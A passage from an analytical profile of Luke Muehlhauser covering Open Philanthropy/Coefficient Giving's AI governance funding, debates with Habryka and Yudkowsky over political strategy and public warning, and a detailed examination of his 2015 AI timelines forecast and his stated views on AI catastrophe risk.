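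Muehlhauser thought the limits made little practical difference. His team had looked for right-of-centre groups for years and found few that met its standard, while other donors had millions, maybe tens of millions, of dollars available for such work. Good Ventures also funded a lot of work that engaged with Republicans.

Habryka disagreed. He estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would discourage people from starting conservative groups. He also thought the original post had left most readers believing that Good Ventures had no such reluctance.

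Muehlhauser's shortage of good applicants doesn't settle the matter, because Habryka's explanation would also account for it. If people believe the largest funder will turn them down, many will never apply, and a grantmaker will have plenty of money and few proposals. A sincere search for conservative groups could find too few for that reason alone. Muehlhauser's invitation to apply was a sensible remedy, but it would have worked better if he had mentioned the limits at the start.

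Muehlhauser also denied the 95% figure, especially for his own team. Habryka agreed that governance might be different, but offered to bet that Good Ventures' share across all of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants was above 90%, excluding money that other donors would have given anyway. Muehlhauser pointed to a large project with several funders and left the discussion. Habryka estimated that the project added about $10 million a year, against roughly $600 million from Good Ventures, so it would take three such projects for other donors' share to reach 5%.

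Later figures tend to support Muehlhauser. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. That was more than double their 2024 contribution, while total giving grew by over 50%. If these round numbers are about right, other donors supplied perhaps 10 to 15% of the total in 2024, before any discount of the kind Habryka wanted.

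Politics has since become a bigger problem for the field. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported that senior Trump administration officials had begun attacking effective altruism, the movement to do the most good through careful reasoning, over its warnings about AI. Coefficient Giving needs conservative allies more than it did in 2024. Its advertisement for Watney's new team, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, lists as one aim building cross-partisan support that "survives changes in power".

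### Approach and spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient's leaders still quote Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020, but they now have more to fund. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divided the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities. Safeguards include technical methods and policy, and capacity means training people and building organisations. Berger and Oehlsen wanted regulation in proportion to the risk and were often sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that Coefficient had no "single theory of change" for making AI go well and was backing a range of approaches.

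He also warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but it did. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in the whole previous year. It attributed the increase partly to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon, and partly to a wave of new donors that it wanted the field to be ready for. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of this new money depended on two stock market listings.

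These totals don't list governance separately, so they don't show how much Muehlhauser's team spends. One grant gives some idea of how the scale has changed. He and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. This is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch over the previous four years. The purpose has changed less, since in 2020 Muehlhauser was already funding research on how AI might develop.

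### Quiet work and public warning

Yudkowsky's message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, everyone will die. He suspected that effective altruists who called the outcome hard to predict chose that wording because it was more socially acceptable. In December 2024 Muehlhauser replied, speaking only for himself, that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody yet understands. Muehlhauser wanted people who held Yudkowsky's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to action.

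But he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. Most concrete progress, he wrote, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Public argument might be necessary but was "far from sufficient". He added that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people doing the less visible work.

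Habryka replied that these efforts might have done more harm than good, though he was not confident of it. He thought export controls were feeding an arms race with China, and that companies' voluntary policies had delayed regulation that did not rely on the companies. He blamed the secrecy for some of this. People who could not state their real concern tied extinction to more partisan, short-term issues, and their work suffered when the government changed.

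Muehlhauser's examples show that quiet work can produce policies, but not that those policies reduce the risk. His own idea of sign uncertainty applies to them as much as to anything he declined to fund. Habryka's alternative is no better tested, since nobody knows whether a more open campaign would have won the same policies or better ones.

MIRI had meanwhile moved towards public campaigning. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, communications and technical research, in that order. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. This plan required warning the public, because no government will agree to something so drastic unless many people believe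 the danger is real.

Muehlhauser had been leading governance grantmaking for at least two years when MIRI turned to policy, but their strategies differed. MIRI made the change because it had lost hope in technical work, while his employer has since more than tripled its spending on technical safety. MIRI also wants a halt, whereas his 2023 ideas would mostly have let companies continue under supervision. He and MIRI agreed that governments mattered, but MIRI's change of strategy is no evidence that licences and audits would be enough.

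His team has also moved somewhat towards public argument. In June 2026 it hired Samantha Wright, who had spent over a decade building campaigns around films and other media and now leads its grantmaking on strategic communications, according to Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright*.

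## What he has said about AI timelines and risk

How soon advanced AI will arrive partly determines whether a funder has time to spend years on research and training before it backs particular policies. Muehlhauser has written about AI timelines since 2011, and has mostly said that nobody, including him, knows when advanced AI will arrive.

### Early warnings against confidence

In 2011 Muehlhauser posted draft sections of a paper he was writing with Anna Salamon, another MIRI researcher. One section was about when people might build "digital intelligence". Muehlhauser and Salamon cited studies in which almost everyone except weather forecasters gave inaccurate probabilities, usually overconfident ones, and warned readers that a gut feeling about the date was probably wrong. But they thought people still had to guess, because decisions such as whether to save for retirement or give money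 to reduce the risk from AI depend partly on the date.

Their simplest method treated each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, as the toss of a weighted coin. If the coin came up "AI" 10% of the time, the chance of 60 years without AI would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, so a weighting that high is hard to believe. At 1%, that chance is about 55%, so the lack of AI is unsurprising. Only 55 years had passed in 2011, but this makes little difference. The record is therefore good evidence against AI arriving next year, but it hardly helps in choosing between AI in 200 years and AI in two million.

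They also suggested measuring progress per unit of research effort instead of per year. If one man digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day, he seems to need 100 days to finish it, but that estimate is useless if 20 more diggers join him. The warning was a good one because AI was about to attract a lot of money and many researchers.

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that it would be misguided to be 90% confident that AI would arrive within a decade, or to be 90% confident that it would not arrive this century. In their finished chapter, published in 2012, they argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100.

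He returned to the subject in May 2013 with *When Will AI Be Created?*, a MIRI blog post that opened with a Mother Jones writer's forecast of human-level AI by 2040. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he suspected that surveys reached too many optimists, and he noted that experts are typically bad at such predictions. MIRI's newsletter quoted his conclusion that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100.

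The 2013 post also listed events that could upset any forecast, such as the collapse of society, a decision to stop for safety reasons, or a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI. In 2015 he thought the tipping point might have been happening when he wrote the post. By then, Stuart Russell had observed that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

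### The 2015 report

Muehlhauser gave his fullest account of AI timelines in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (October 2015), four months after he joined GiveWell. He wrote it to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of AI risk. He did not search the literature, because he had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and felt he already knew where the best work was. Much of that work came from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano published research.

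He began by defining what to forecast. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Muehlhauser made the definition specific enough to check. He required the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with no more than six months of training for each job and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

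The cost condition is extremely loose. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the machine may cost $300,000 an hour and still qualify, so the definition is about what machines can do at all and has little to do with when employers would want them. For effects on the job market, he suggested asking when machines could do 70% of occupations at the same cost as human workers. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only when a machine could match a 90th-percentile worker, at any price, in a few jobs such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. Machines might reach these milestones many years apart, and few forecasters had made clear which one they meant.

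Muehlhauser trusted Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, more than other expert surveys, which had mostly questioned people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever was available. Müller and Bostrom had included a group made up of the 100 most cited living AI scientists. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes this group as mostly technical researchers, relatively old and based in the US. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The mean dates were later, at 2034, 2072 and 2168, because some respondents named very distant years.

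People who expect AI soon might be more willing to answer such a survey. To test this, Müller and Bostrom had pressed 17 of the scientists who had not replied, and the two who then answered gave earlier dates than the average. Muehlhauser considered this weak evidence against such a bias.

He was more troubled by a pattern in Grace's collection of published forecasts. The median forecast had moved later by about one year for every year that passed, always staying between 10 and 50 years away. Perhaps people with no idea when a technology will arrive feel that anything under 10 years is too soon and anything over 50 sounds overconfident. If so, they were giving answers that seemed reasonable to say, and we can learn very little about AI from them. He still thought the surveys were somewhat informative, since experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not.

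The usual alternative was to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and work out when computers of that power would become affordable. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that such computers already cost about $3 an hour. Another gave a date between 2042 and 2087. Muehlhauser distrusted this approach because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others.

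Hardware forecasts agreed fairly well with the expert surveys. Muehlhauser pointed out that this agreement was weaker support than it looked, because Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's well-known forecasts might have influenced the experts.

### What he changed in 2016

Muehlhauser revised the report in April, May and July 2016. GiveWell's copy of the original, Muehlhauser (2015), has the same definition of HLMI, survey figures and personal forecast as the later version, but is less critical of forecasts based on hardware. In 2015 he listed the method's weaknesses but still found it "interesting" that its results agreed with expert opinion. In April 2016 he added that Open Philanthropy was inclined to give the method very little weight, and he called the agreement only "a bit interesting". He also objected that these forecasts count operations per second and so miss other advances, such as better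 algorithms, that could matter just as much.

His own forecast did not change, so he had probably never based much of it on hardware. He had said that when he persuaded other people to change one part of their reasoning about timelines, their overall estimates rarely shifted, which suggested that the reasoning had not produced the estimates. He admitted that this might be true of him too.

The main addition, in May, concerned the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much, so people should discount today's forecasts. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down many old predictions to read them in context. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated even the hype of that period. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was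 mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks.

About 70% of the individual forecasts in Grace's collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. This concentration makes it harder to dismiss new forecasts by pointing to old failures, because those failures came mostly from one early period. It also makes the collection a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

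### Ten to 120 years

Muehlhauser wrote that people knew "very little" about HLMI timelines. He thought there was a 70% chance that HLMI would arrive something like 10 to 120 years later (October 2025 to October 2135). In the same report, he "confidently" predicted that it would not arrive within ten years.

These two statements are somewhat at odds. If he split the 30% outside his 70% interval equally between early and late dates, he gave HLMI a 15% chance of arriving before October 2025. Few people would say they were confident of something they thought only 85% likely. He would also have thought early arrival slightly more likely than the median expert in the survey, who gave a 10% chance by 2024.

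But he never said that he had split the remaining 30% equally. A 5% chance before 2025 and a 25% chance after 2135 would also leave 70% in the middle, and would fit his prediction much better. He also explained in a footnote that the interval was unstable, and that if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he would be about as likely to say 15 to 90 years as 10 to 150. Even with equal tails, a range of 15 to 90 years would leave less than 15% for the first ten years. The far end would be 2105 in one range and 2165 in the other.

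He seems to have arrived at the prediction and the interval separately. He based the prediction partly on a list of what existing AI systems lacked and a guess at how soon, at the earliest, anyone could supply it. The interval was a looser impression based on everything he knew. He apparently did not check the two against each other, but the interval was too rough for the mismatch to matter much.

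The ten years ended in October 2025, and he was right. The government's list had 840 detailed occupations when he wrote, so a machine that failed at more than 42 of them would not count as HLMI. The building trades, repair work and food preparation alone include more than 42. No machine in 2025 could rewire a house or run a restaurant kitchen as well as the median worker, even at 10,000 times the cost. As of December 2026, machines still fail at enough physical jobs to rule out HLMI.

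Office work is harder to judge. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that AI agents could control a browser or a computer to do "some tasks" without supervision, which is far short of doing most office jobs. Agents have since become much more capable, and today they come much closer to meeting a version of Muehlhauser's definition limited to desk jobs. He had expected this unevenness, writing that by the time a machine reached human level at the last occupation it needed, it would probably be far better than people at many of the others.

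Unemployment could stay low even after machines can do office jobs, because employers take time to adopt new technology. According to *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay, personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable in them. The essay's rough median estimate for AI is ten years.

The successful prediction is only weak evidence that he was good at forecasting AI. Suppose one person was 95% sure that HLMI would not arrive by 2025 and another was 85% sure. The first gave the actual outcome only about 1.1 times the probability that the second did (0.95 ÷ 0.85), so the outcome barely distinguishes them. His prediction also doesn't show whether he foresaw how far AI would get by 2025, since he predicted only that it would fall short of a very demanding standard.

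Muehlhauser does not seem to have published another range of dates since, but he kept studying forecasting. In 2019 he looked at old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because they were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. His own 2015 forecast avoids the first problem, since he defined HLMI precisely enough for the forecast to be scored.

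Wide ranges for AI timelines are still common. The recent expert forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* include a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which excludes physical jobs.

### Open Philanthropy's estimate

Open Philanthropy's best-known early forecast was Karnofsky's. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He considered this figure moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

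Transformative AI is mostly an easier milestone than HLMI. An AI that greatly sped up a few important sciences could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it couldn't cook or negotiate. Karnofsky's figure is therefore not an estimate of when HLMI will arrive, and the figure wasn't Muehlhauser's.

Karnofsky used Muehlhauser's report. He agreed that the survey of highly cited scientists was the best available, and noted that both its median and its mean implied a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years. But he suspected that the scientists had answered without much thought, and he gave much more weight to long technical discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that the three were close friends and fairly junior, and that they were not a representative sample.

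Muehlhauser's interval can be roughly compared with this figure. If he spread his 70% evenly over the 110 years, each year gets about 0.6%, and the ten and a half years from October 2025 to May 2036 get about 7%. Adding the 15% for earlier dates gives a 22% chance of HLMI by 2036, or about 12% if earlier dates get only 5%. Either way, he gave the harder milestone more than the 10% that Karnofsky set as a minimum for the easier one. The two men's views were compatible, and Muehlhauser's numbers, taken literally, imply if anything a higher chance of advanced AI by 2036.

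Berger and Oehlsen recalled that 10% by 2036 "felt very bold at the time", and thought some of Open Philanthropy's early views about AI progress now looked accurate or even conservative. Yudkowsky remembers Open Philanthropy's record very differently. In December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, inviting readers to challenge his belief that it had held bad timelines, reached them by bad reasoning and let them control its funding. His main example was a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, with a median date 30 years away.

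Both accounts can be accurate, because a 10% chance by 2036 is consistent with a median around 2050. Berger and Oehlsen were defending the 10% estimate, while Yudkowsky was criticizing the median. Yudkowsky's criticism reveals little about Muehlhauser, whose 2015 interval was too wide to imply any particular median.

### How likely he thinks disaster is

Berger and Oehlsen also wrote that Open Philanthropy had always considered good outcomes from AI the most likely. Muehlhauser's own view is much more pessimistic. In the reply to Yudkowsky where he defended behind-the-scenes policy work, posted as lukeprog, he wrote that his "inside view" since 2010 had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power.

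An inside view is what a person concludes from their own model of a question, before considering what others think. Muehlhauser also has an "all-things-considered view", for which he weighs how comparable cases have turned out and partly defers to many other people who have thought about AI. This view is "more agnostic", and he wrote that it had not consistently put disaster above "the 'probably' line". If that line is 50%, he has sometimes, but not always, thought disaster more likely than not.

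Both views are conditional on somebody building superintelligence without much better preparation, and he gave no probability or date for that. They are therefore consistent with his very wide timelines and with some hope that better policy would change the conditions.

Muehlhauser's inside view is close to a statement he quoted from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Both include the word "probably" and limit the claim to something like current conditions. Yudkowsky's slogan has neither qualification. Muehlhauser attributed the difference to how confident anyone can be, rather than to social pressure. He had made much the same argument about dates in 2011.

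This answers Yudkowsky's suspicion of social hedging as far as Muehlhauser's own words go, but he also defers to other people. If they hedge for social reasons, or because they defer to one another, their caution will make his all-things-considered view milder without giving him new evidence. Karnofsky made a similar mistake in 2012 when he assumed that silent experts had good arguments against MIRI. But someone who never defers has no protection against errors in his own model, and nobody has been able to test the effects of superintelligence. Deferring seems reasonable here, provided the other people formed their opinions independently.

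Commenters also questioned the social side of the argument. David Moss asked how listeners understand such statements, since they may take "AI will kill us all" as hyperbole and "a high risk" to mean that disaster almost certainly won't happen. Another commenter thought social pressure among effective altruists worked in the opposite direction, so that people who privately considered the idea nonsense would politely call the outcome hard to predict.

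The claim about 2010, when he had not yet joined MIRI, is a recollection from well over a decade later, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In a 2012 chapter, he and Salamon argued that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could destroy everything people value. That fits his recollection, although "could" is a much weaker claim than "probably".

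He had also sounded pessimistic in an older comment in *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*. He explained that by a "theory of victory" he meant a plausible account of how things might turn out well. He wrote that his theory for climate change would include more likely outcomes than his theory for AI, because he thought success with AI was less likely.
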